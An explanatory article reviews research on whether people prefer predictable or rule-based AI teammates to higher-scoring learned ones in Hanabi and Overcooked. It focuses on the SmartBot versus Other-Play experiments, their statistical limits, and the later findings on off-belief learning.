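# Do people prefer predictable AI teammates to higher-scoring adaptive ones?

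## What do predictable, adaptive and interpretable mean for an AI teammate?

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that work on the same task as partners. Much of the experimental work uses cooperative games, because a game gives every team a score and researchers can repeat it with many people. A person plays with a computer-controlled partner, called an agent, and researchers record the team score and the person's subjective rating of the agent. The team score is an objective result, such as points in a card game or soups delivered in a cooking game. The subjective rating comes from a questionnaire or a choice between two partners.

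*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people clearly preferred a partner that followed hand-written rules to one trained by machine learning, although team scores with the two did not differ significantly. A broader claim is that people would rather have a predictable AI teammate than a more capable one that adjusts to them. Whether the evidence supports this claim depends a good deal on what "predictable" and "adjusts" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

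### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI research and likened it to a cooperative form of solitaire. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees their partner's hand but not their own. In the two-player version, each holds five cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one pile per color (a "firework") in order from 1 to 5, and its score is the sum of the top cards, at most 25.

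On each turn a player does one of the following:

- Give a hint. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a color or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it.
- Discard a card. The team gets a hint token back and the player draws a new card.
- Play a card, whether or not the player knows what it is. A card that fits goes on its pile, and a 5 also earns back a hint token. A card that doesn't fit is lost, along with one of the team's three bombs (some versions call them lives).

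A Hanabi game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third bomb, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn. Studies differ on how they score a team that loses its third bomb. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, applies the strict rule, a score of 0. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let the team keep its points. Readers comparing Hanabi averages across papers need to know which rule each paper used.

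Hanabi is difficult because hints can be ambiguous. Suppose a player holds a red 1 that would fit and a red 4 that would not. The hint "red" applies to both cards, so the player can't tell from the hint alone which one to play. If both players assume that the newest card in a hint is the one to play, a single hint token is enough. Such a shared, partly arbitrary rule is called a convention. Good Hanabi teams depend on conventions, and a player who interprets a hint using the wrong one will confidently play the wrong card.

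Overcooked is a video game about cooking under time pressure. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version that most researchers use. Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At every time step, each chef moves one square, waits, or interacts with the object in front of it. The chefs put three onions into a pot, where they cook for 20 time steps. A chef then plates the soup and carries it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. Carroll and colleagues counted points over 400 time steps, while McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave one point per soup over 1,000 steps, so raw scores are hard to compare across studies.

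Five kitchens have become standard:

- Cramped Room is one small shared space, where the chefs easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a separate area. One is better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup, so it pays to divide the work.
- Coordination Ring is a small room with an obstacle in the middle, which leaves a loop to walk around.
- Forced Coordination separates the chefs so that neither can serve a soup alone.
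- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter. The quick solution, which many players miss at first, is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around.

In the ring-shaped kitchens, two chefs can circle clockwise or counterclockwise, and either direction works as long as both choose the same one. The walkway is only one square wide. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that if both chefs step toward the same square, neither moves. Chefs circling in opposite directions therefore block each other when they meet, until one backs up.

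### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Most of the learned agents in these studies are trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, takes in what the agent can observe and assigns a probability to each possible action. At first the actions are close to random. When a series of actions leads to a reward, such as for serving a soup, the training algorithm changes the network to make those actions more likely in those situations. It repeats this many times (McDonald and Gonzalez trained for 500 million steps). The algorithm maximizes the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. The reward is usually the game's own score, in which case the formula doesn't include how easy the agent is for a human partner to follow.

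A cooperative agent needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to get is a copy of itself. Training this way is called self-play. It trains two policies, π₁ and π₂, together to maximize J(π₁, π₂), their expected team score. The method produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to cooperative games. In a contest, an opponent who departs from optimal play can only help the agent, but a teammate who does so hurts both players, most of all when the agent was counting on the optimal move.

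Self-play also produces private conventions. Suppose that early in training one copy happens to hint "blue" just before the other plays its leftmost card, and the card fits. The reward strengthens both the hint and the response, and after enough repetitions "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this code as an example. The choice of colour is arbitrary, and another training run might have settled on green. The code is efficient for the two copies, but a human who receives the hint learns only which cards are blue.

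Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a point if they pull the same one. They can't talk beforehand, so they can only pick at random, for an average of 0.1 points. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Choosing at random among the other nine yields an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, while the 0.9 lever yields 0.9 if both strangers see that it is the only one they can single out. Self-play agents never choose it. Each pair settles on a 1-point lever and earns the full point in training, but its agents fail when matched with an agent from another run that settled on a different lever. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar dilemma in a toy version of Hanabi, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, so the problem remains relevant to agents built on language models.

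Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with, and it quickly exposes private conventions. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. In one mismatched pair, one agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

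Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without prior agreement. Hu and colleagues proposed a method for this called Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colors for each copy of the agent during training and maximizes the average score over all relabelings. A code that depends on one particular color then no longer helps, and the same type of agent's average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Relabeling cannot remove secret codes that treat all colors alike, though, and one of the retrained agents used the rule "any color hint means play your fifth card".

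Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three bombs in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three bombs in 85% of games. That self-play agent, a stronger variant, had scored 20.99 with agents of the same type from other training runs, so playing well with similar agents evidently doesn't guarantee playing well with people. The theory behind Other-Play assumes a partner who has also prepared for meeting strangers, and Siu and colleagues object that human Hanabi players don't prepare this way. They commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

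In Overcooked, the private conventions cover which route to take and which pot to use. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents in Coordination Ring relied on movement in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the job. The agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human filled the other pot.

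### Telling the properties apart

"Rule-based" and "learned" describe where an agent's behavior comes from. SmartBot, a Hanabi program by Arthur O'Dwyer, follows rules that he wrote, while the self-play agents learned their behavior in training. A rule-based agent can still be hard to predict, because it may rely on a search that a person could hardly run in their head. According to Siu and colleagues, a rule-based agent that won a 2018 Hanabi competition uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations before each move.

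"Fixed" and "adaptive" describe whether an agent changes its behavior based on what it has seen its current partner do. For example, a chef is adaptive if it watches its partner circle counterclockwise twice and from then on plans its own trips counterclockwise. Learned agents are often fixed, because their networks don't change after training and every partner gets the same policy. One borderline case is an agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a model of human play. When it carried onions around the ring, it tended to follow the route the human had chosen. They call this adaptivity, and the agent was responding to its partner in the moment, but its network was frozen. They leave for future work an agent that works out during play which kind of human it has met.

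*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable from legible motion in robots that work beside people, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller account. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In their example, a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that lie close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either object. A reach that swings wide of the wrong object is less predictable but more legible, because it reveals the goal early.

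An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a chef carrying an onion goes equally often to a top pot and a bottom pot, and starts by stepping up on 90% of trips to the top pot and 30% of trips to the bottom one. The step up is highly predictable, at 0.9, to someone who knows the chef is going to the top pot. Someone who sees only the step would put the chance that the top pot is the goal at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A sidestep that occurs on 5% of trips to the top pot and 0.5% of trips to the bottom one is much harder to predict, but seeing it raises that chance to about 0.91. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, some exaggeration helped people read a robot's movement, but beyond a certain point it confused them and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing.

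In their model, the observer expects the robot to minimize some cost, such as the length of its path, and they name finding the cost each observer has in mind as a key challenge. Predictability therefore depends on both the agent and the observer. Measuring it on the agent alone, for example by action entropy, leaves out the observer's expectations. Action entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, even if the observer expects something else.

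A Hanabi agent that hints a color to mean "discard your first card" is deterministic if it always makes its top-rated move. The same cards and history then produce the same hint every time, so its action entropy is zero, but a person who meets it for the first time cannot predict what it will do next. Conversely, a chef that picks at random between two onion dispensers has some entropy, but its partner knows it will fetch onions.

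An agent's predictability also depends on a person's experience with it. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents follow one exact path to the serving counter even when a human stood in the way. People learned this and kept clear, so the agents became more predictable to them without changing. Prior habits matter in the same way. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two learned agents, Rank Bot, which signals a playable card mainly by its rank, and Color Bot, which signals it mainly by its color. Someone used to rank hints would presumably find Rank Bot easy to anticipate and Color Bot baffling.

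An agent is interpretable if a person can understand why it acts the way it does. If it gives a hint about a 5 that a teammate is about to discard, anyone who knows that each color has only one 5 can understand why. But if an agent discards its third card whenever it gets the hint "red", a person could predict this perfectly after ten games and still have no idea why it does it.

A reliable teammate gets its job done, but how it does so may be hard to predict. For example, a chef might deliver its share of soups in every game but take a different route each time. A teammate can also be completely predictable but useless, like a chef that goes to the corridor at the start of every game and stays there.

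### Trust, and the questions people answer

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior that depends on trust but also on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. In Hanabi, a player who plays a card unseen because of a partner's hint is relying on that partner, regardless of how much trust they later report on a questionnaire.

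Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper mill operators showed the opposite problem, disuse, when distrust led them to reject automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They put reliability, predictability and ability under performance, and understandability, the closest term to interpretability, under process. Because predictability is only one of several grounds for trust on this account, a high trust rating doesn't by itself show that a partner was predictable.

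Many of the questionnaires go back to research on human-robot work. Guy Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describes fluency as a well-synchronized team's "coordinated meshing of joint activities" and collects ways to measure it, both by questionnaire and by objective measures. Siu and colleagues took most of their items from Hoffman's collection. After each game, participants rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After playing with both agents, they answered eight comparative questions, also on a seven-point scale. These are the items that bear most directly on predictability and preference:

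| What the item is meant to measure | Statement after each game | Comparison at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The agent and I have good teamwork | None |
| Legibility | I understand the agent's intentions | Which agent did you understand more? |
| Legibility | The agent does not understand my intentions | Which agent understood you better? |
| Trust | I do not trust the agent | Which agent did you trust more? |
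| Predictability | The agent is not a reliable teammate | Which agent was more reliable? |
| Mental workload | None | Which agent caused the greater workload? |
| Preference | None | Which agent did you prefer playing with? |

The predictability row is the weak one because it covers reliability, and a person could well call a partner unreliable for throwing away good cards, even if they saw it coming. None of the items measures whether the participant could tell what the agent would do next. The second legibility row has a similar flaw, since it covers how well the agent read the human, while Dragan and Srinivasa defined legibility by how well the human can read the agent. The paper's abstract also lists "interpretability" among its measures, but the questionnaire puts the questions about understanding under legibility.

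Overcooked studies cover much the same things more briefly. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 130 participants rated each agent on how well they understood its intentions, its contribution and the teamwork, then ranked pairs of agents on fluency, preference and understanding. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, people played a 45-second round with each of two partners and said which they preferred. McDonald and Gonzalez note that predictability is among the traits people most often ask for in AI teammates, but that few experiments have tested how it affects a team beyond such survey answers.

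### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that people prefer the more predictable partner when team scores are equal. The strong form is that they prefer it even when their team scores lower with it. If only the weak form holds, a designer can use predictability as a tie-breaker without lowering the team's score. If the strong form holds, training for score alone will sometimes produce teammates that people reject in favor of lower-scoring ones.

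The Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues bears only on the weak form, and it is incomplete evidence even there. It found no statistically significant difference in scores, but with 29 participants that does not show the scores were equal. The study also did not measure predictability directly, and the two agents differed in many other ways. The learned agent was an Other-Play network trained in advance that could not retrain itself on its human partner, so the result does not show how people feel about a partner that does adapt. To support the strong form, a study would have to show people choosing a predictable partner even though their teams score lower with it.

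## What did the first Hanabi comparison of a rule-based and a learned partner find?

Siu and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, predicted that people would score higher with a learned agent trained by Other-Play than with the rule-based SmartBot, and would like it better. They expected this because reinforcement learning had already produced superhuman players of competitive games, and Other-Play was designed for unfamiliar partners. Their experiment, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, supported neither prediction.

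### The two agents

SmartBot belongs to a series of Hanabi programs by Arthur O'Dwyer. One of the simpler programs just points out playable cards and averages about 17 points in two-player games with a copy of itself. Others also warn about valuable cards and draw inferences, and average about 21. SmartBot averages about 23. Its distinctive rule is to prefer playing cards that its partner doesn't know it can identify.

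Suppose hints have narrowed one of SmartBot's cards down to the red 2 or the blue 2, and only the red 2 can be played. SmartBot can see both blue 2s in its partner's hand, so its own card must be the red one. The partner can't see those blue 2s and might spend a hint token on the card. SmartBot saves the token by playing the card immediately.

*The Hanabi Challenge* describes hand-coded bots of this kind as using human-style conventions, so a person should often be able to read a hint from SmartBot as they would one from another person. Siu and colleagues chose SmartBot because its code was available and it had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent. They found no earlier test of it with humans or with unfamiliar agents.

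Other-Play changes what the learned agent is rewarded for in training. Instead of the self-play objective J(π₁, π₂), Hu and colleagues maximize

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a relabeling of the colors drawn at random for each game. With five colors there are 120 possible relabelings. The partner sees a "blue" hint as blue in only one game out of five on average, so a private code based on that color usually fails and training stops reinforcing it. A hint that simply marks the card to be played works under every relabeling, because the partner sees the right card marked whatever the color is called.

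The method protects only against arbitrary uses of color. Ranks have a fixed order, and each color has three 1s but only one 5, so swapping ranks would change the game. A private code based on ranks can therefore still develop during training.

The agent that Siu and colleagues used was also trained to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and colleagues found that this extra task encourages agents to act on solid information. With both additions, agents from separate training runs averaged 22.07 points together, the best result in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Their board game players had also tried this version.

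### The experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 29 adults, who took part by video conference in sessions of 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Each received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which agent was which. The researchers varied which agent came first so that practice would not favor either one.

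Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two agents at the end. The researchers did not control the order of the deck. Some decks make a perfect score impossible, so luck accounts for part of the score difference between any two games.

The researchers fitted a regression to the scores and post-game ratings with four factors: the agent, the player's self-rated Hanabi experience, whether the game was in the first or second block of three, and its position within that block. They also accounted for differences between players. For the final comparisons, they tested whether the average answer differed from the neutral midpoint of the scale.

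### Scores, preferences and experience

Neither the type of agent (p = 0.709) nor experience (p = 0.221) had a significant effect on the score. Scores improved from the first block to the second (p = 0.009), which the researchers attribute to people learning as they played.

In the final comparison, participants favored SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it more and felt better understood by it. They also thought it was the better Hanabi player, was more reliable and understood the game better. All seven results remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. Answers to the eighth question, about mental workload, were split. Comments suggest that some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it, which may partly explain the split.

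The ratings after each game are less one-sided. Five of the twelve statements showed a significant effect involving the type of agent: those about the team's play, teamwork, comfort, understanding the agent's intentions and being understood by it. Neither the type of agent nor experience had a significant effect on trust. Experience affected ratings of the statement "The agent is not a reliable teammate", which was meant to measure predictability, but the type of agent did not. People distinguished between the agents on this item only when they compared them directly at the end.

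On all five statements, more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. The researchers split the participants into 19 "experts", who had rated their experience above 5 on the seven-point scale, and 10 "novices", who had rated it 5 or lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot, but experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on all five statements. The gap between the groups was 0.75 standard deviations for the statement that the team was playing well. For the other four statements it was more than one standard deviation, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

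These group comparisons are less certain than they look. Their 85 degrees of freedom imply that the tests treated 87 ratings as independent, although each of the 29 participants gave three. Even people who chose 5, mildly agreeing that they were experienced, counted as "novices", so the study provides little evidence about people who are new to Hanabi.

The paper's results section doesn't report how many of the 29 participants preferred the rule-based teammate, SmartBot, though an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article states that all of them reported a clear preference for it. The caption to the paper's chart of the final comparisons says that "all" showed a significant preference for SmartBot, apart from workload, but "all" refers to the questions, not the participants. The average answer to a question can clearly favor SmartBot even if several people prefer Other-Play. In their discussion, Siu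 and colleagues attribute the negative comments about Other-Play to "some participants".

In TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021), co-author Ross Allen described the reaction more bluntly: "In short, they hated it."

### High scorers who still chose SmartBot

Players who scored clearly higher with Other-Play are the relevant ones for the strong form of the claim, that people prefer the predictable partner even at a lower score. Siu and colleagues describe three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. When asked which agent they preferred playing with, all three chose the most extreme answer in favor of SmartBot. The player with the highest combined score also preferred SmartBot, with a rating of 6 out of 7.

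| Participant | Self-rated experience | First partner | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Each total covers three games, so the maximum is 75. Participant 20 averaged about 23 points per game with Other-Play and 12 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Practice can't explain the gap in scores, because this participant played with Other-Play first and so had more experience when playing with SmartBot. The same is true of participants 6 and 2.

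These cases are the study's only direct evidence for the strong form. They show that some people prefer a partner with which they scored much lower, but not how common this is. The researchers picked the four players after seeing the results, three of them for an exceptionally good game with Other-Play. All four were also experts by the study's definition, and experts were the group that disliked Other-Play.

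A fairer test would count how many of the participants who scored higher with Other-Play chose SmartBot. The paper gives only some of the data needed for this. Of the ten participants whose two totals differed most, by at least 17 points each, six did better with Other-Play. The table includes three of those six, but the results section does not give the preferences of the other three. If the press claim that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot is true, then all six chose the agent with which they had scored at least 17 points lower, and the case for the strong form would be considerably better than the paper suggests.

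It is also unclear which partner these players would have chosen if the choice had affected their winnings. The $50 prize rewarded a high score, but answers to the preference question had no effect on who won it. Someone who enjoyed playing with SmartBot more might still pick Other-Play for a game with money at stake.

### Why did experts dislike Other-Play?

The clearest complaint was that Other-Play ignored hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant said. This is irritating, and it also hurts the team, because the hint has used up a token and the card may be gone for good. According to Jaime Peña, another of the researchers, one participant got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play. Another thought the rule-based agent was dumb but workable, while the learned one seemed to understand the rules but didn't play like part of a team.

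One of the two explanations Siu and colleagues offer is that Other-Play training can leave private conventions in place, which a person could work out only by watching the agent for a long time. This is plausible, but their example is weak. They cite agents that use color hints to mean "discard your fifth card". Hu and colleagues describe the rule as "play your fifth card", and they found it in an agent trained without the extra prediction task, so the example doesn't show that the agent in the human experiment had any such convention.

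Siu and colleagues' other explanation draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, in which experts recognize a situation as a familiar type and do what usually works, without comparing many options. An experienced Hanabi player who sees a hint on a newly drawn card immediately takes it as a signal to play that card. If the partner doesn't follow the usual patterns, this knowledge doesn't help and may mislead the player. Novices have fewer habits to disrupt, which would explain why they rated the two agents about equally.

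As further support, the researchers note that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games (0.247) but not in Other-Play games (0.188). With 87 games per agent, a gap that small could easily arise by chance, so it is poor evidence that expertise was less useful with Other-Play. The ratings support the explanation better than the scores do.

Neither explanation separates unpredictable play from bad play. If an agent discards a card that its partner has just marked as playable, the partner is surprised and the team is worse off. People might dislike such a move just as much if they expected it. Siu and colleagues seem to recognize this when they propose filters to stop learned agents from making "obvious" mistakes and heavier training penalties for moves that break trust. Allen suggests another remedy, an agent that can explain a strange move afterwards, and expects this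 to change the ratings even if the agent played as before. The experiment did not test this.

### Was it the rules or the human conventions?

The experiment compared one rule-based agent with one learned agent. Its statistical analysis accounts for differences between people but not between agents of the same type, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. Some later work still made that general claim, including *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), which states that people regard rule-based agents as better teammates. A follow-up with 241 people tested more kinds of agent.

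The most serious problem is that SmartBot differed from Other-Play in two ways. A programmer wrote its rules, and those rules resemble the way people play. Either difference could explain the preference, but the second seems more likely to matter to a player who never sees the code.

Hand-written rules can be as hard for people to understand as learned ones. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) describes a five-player strategy based on a hat-guessing puzzle. The player giving a hint converts each hand they can see into a number from 0 to 7 that stands for an instruction, such as "play your leftmost card". They add up the numbers, divide by eight and signal the remainder through their choice of hint. Each of the other players subtracts the numbers for the hands they can see to get their own instruction. The strategy averages more than 24 points, but a person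 who didn't know the code wouldn't understand the hints.

Two rule-based agents can also misinterpret each other's hints. Eger and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated games for each pairing of their agents. Paired with copies of themselves, their most complete agent averaged 17.1 points and an older rule-based agent averaged 12.8, but the two averaged only 6.9 together. The older agent sometimes gives a random hint when it has no better move, and the newer one interprets every hint as a message about what to play or discard.

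That newer agent is a deliberate attempt to build in human expectations. Eger and colleagues started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, in particular that a remark should be relevant and should not be ambiguous. Before giving a hint, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It decides what it wants the human to do with each card: play it, discard it, possibly discard it, or keep it.
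2. For every legal hint, it predicts the response. It assumes that the human will play a hinted card that could be playable, and otherwise discard it if it could be expendable.
3. It rejects any hint that would lead the human to play the wrong card or to discard one worth keeping.
4. It scores the remaining hints, with 3 points for a useful play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding an expendable one, and gives the hint with the highest total.

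The "full" version of the agent interprets the human's hints by the same logic, so it acts on a hint that seems to mean "play this". An "intentional" version uses that logic to give hints but plays a card only when it is certain the card fits.

Eger and colleagues tested both versions and the older agent with 224 people, who played 1,211 games. In their first games, each with a randomly assigned agent, people scored higher with the intentional version than with the older agent (p < 0.0001) or the full version (p = 0.03). Over all the games, people also scored higher with the full version than with the older agent, and their scores with the full and intentional versions no longer differed significantly. So people's scores varied a good deal between rule-based agents.

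Players' enjoyment also seems to have differed between versions, even at similar scores. Among people who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with the full version rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with the intentional version. The numbers are small, and the difference is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Still, the result fits the complaint about Other-Play, because the version people enjoyed more was the one that acted on their hints. People also liked an agent more if they thought it had played intentionally (a rank correlation of 0.45), although liking a partner may make people more likely to see purpose in its moves.

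Liang and colleagues (2019) tested another rule-based agent built on Grice's maxims in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*. According to Siu and colleagues, people averaged about 15 points with each of the two Gricean agents, close to the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues recorded for Other-Play. The only significant difference in Liang and colleagues' survey was that people were more likely to mistake the Gricean agent for a human. Neither Gricean study included a learned agent, so neither can separate the effect of rules from the effect of conventions.

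An experiment could test whether people care if a partner's behavior is learned or rule-based by adding a learned agent that follows human conventions and a rule-based agent that doesn't. The learned agent is feasible, since *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models* trains an agent on a model of how people decide. If people liked that agent as much as SmartBot, the origin of its behavior would not matter to them.

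### Fixed partners and short acquaintance

Other-Play's policy was fixed in advance, but its network keeps a memory of the moves so far and could in principle respond to a partner's habits. However, it was trained only with relabeled copies of itself, which did little to make it distinguish one kind of partner from another. An expert who kept hinting at the newest card to mean "play this" could not teach it that convention.

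The humans, not the agents, had to adapt, and they had three games with each agent to do so. That is probably enough to notice that a partner ignores certain hints, but not to work out what it is doing instead. Siu and colleagues suggest running longer experiments and telling people more about their partner. With twenty games, or a one-page guide to the agent's habits, people might have found Other-Play much easier to predict without any change to its play.

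## Did the Hanabi result hold with more players and more kinds of agent?

In 2025 Siu and colleagues published a larger follow-up to their SmartBot experiment. They analyzed data from 241 people, who each played four games of Hanabi with one agent and four with another, from a pool of eight. People gave some of the highest ratings to learned agents, which counts against a general preference for hand-written rules. It is harder to tell whether people still preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, the comparison Siu and colleagues made in 2021.

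Tests with people are slow and expensive, so in the follow-up the researchers wanted to predict how much people would like a partner using measures computed from games between AI agents. Three of the eight agents were rule-based: SmartBot, HolmesBot (a weaker program from the same series), and RandomBot, which picks its moves at random. The learned agents included ones trained with Other-Play, Any-Play (a later method that uses more varied training partners), and off-belief learning.

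Participants rated each agent on a set of statements, and the researchers added up the answers into one teamwork rating. During play, participants could also press a button to flag individual moves as questionable. At the end, they answered seven questions directly comparing their two agents.

### Off-belief learning

When a partner hints that a card is green, the player knows that it is green. The player may also infer that the card is playable, but that inference is correct only if both players use color hints that way. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) asked how well an agent can play if it relies only on what hints directly reveal, while still planning ahead and expecting its partner to do the same.

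Their method separates how an agent interprets the past from what it expects of the future. The agent interprets all earlier moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, and assumes that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of an action a after a history h is

Q(a | h) = E_{s ∼ B₀(h)} [r(s, a) + V₁(s′)],

where B₀(h) is the agent's belief about the hidden cards if π₀ made the earlier moves, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state of the game, and V₁ is the expected number of further points if both players use π₁. Training for Hanabi goes roughly like this:

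1. The researchers start with a π₀ that moves at random. They train a network on its games to guess a player's own hand from what that player has seen. A random player hints "green" regardless of whether the card is useful, so the network learns that the hint means green and nothing more.
2. On each turn of a training game, the agent chooses a move. The program draws a possible hand from the network's guess and applies the move to an imaginary copy of the game with that hand.
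3. In the imaginary game, the partner responds with the current version of π₁. The points that follow determine how the agent values the move.
4. When π₁ stops changing, it becomes the "level 1" agent. The researchers then repeat the process with level 1 as the new π₀ to get level 2, and so on.

A level 1 agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a pet that is hidden from Bob, and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

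Self-play agents learn a code for the light bulb, but half of them learn that "on" means dog and half that it means cat. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, each pair scored either +10 or −10. The level 1 agents always removed the barrier and earned 5 points with any partner trained with the same method. Bob learns nothing from the bulb if he treats Alice's choice as random, so Alice has no reason to use it.

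In Hanabi, level 1 averages 20.92 points when paired with a copy of itself, without any conventions. More than 60% of the cards it plays have a known color and rank. For about 28%, only the rank is known, and Hu and colleagues found on inspection that those cards were safe to play whatever their color. Level 2 interprets its partner's past moves as those of a level 1 player, who hints to share useful facts, so it can infer that a card is probably useful because the partner spent a token on it. Later levels build on this, and by level 4 the agent's mix of color and rank knowledge when it plays a card is close to a human's.

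Hu and colleagues tested the agents with three partners they had not trained with. Rank Bot and Color Bot signal playable cards by rank and by color, and Clone Bot imitates human games from an online board game site. Average scores, with 0 for a team that loses its third bomb, were as follows:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
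| Other-Play | 24.14 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent, which explains the score of 22.81. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play consistently ends up using rank hints to mean "play this card". This may be why people complained that Other-Play threw away cards its partner had just pointed out. People who used a color hint to mean "play this card" were using the same convention as Color Bot, and Other-Play averages only about 4 points with Color Bot.

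Hu and colleagues note that human players choose their discards to be as predictable as possible, and that they adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game. Off-belief agents do neither. Like Other-Play agents, they are trained but don't learn a new partner's habits.

### Which agents did people rate highly?

The off-belief agents were among the highest-rated partners in the 2025 follow-up. People also scored more points with them than with Other-Play or Any-Play. Hu and colleagues had predicted the advantage over Other-Play from the Clone Bot results. For these agents, people's preferences didn't conflict with the team's performance.

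Participants liked the off-belief agents even though no programmer wrote the agents' rules and their training used no human games. This partly settles whether people care if a partner's behavior is learned. A likely reason is that a level 1 agent's hints are useful for what they literally say, so a newcomer can use them right away. Level 1 also takes its partner's hints literally, which might annoy an expert who means "play this" and has to use another hint token to get the card played, though that is still much better than seeing the card discarded.

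The result doesn't show that readability was the cause, though. The off-belief agents also scored higher as partners, and the study did not include an equally readable but lower-scoring version.

The follow-up is confusing about how people rated SmartBot and Other-Play. In the main text, the researchers call the two agents' ratings comparable and say that this agrees with the 2021 experiment. But the best-known finding from 2021 was that people clearly favored SmartBot on seven of eight questions. In an appendix, the researchers describe the ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play as markedly lower than those of the other agents, excluding RandomBot. Those other agents include SmartBot, so the appendix fits the 2021 preference much better than the main text does.

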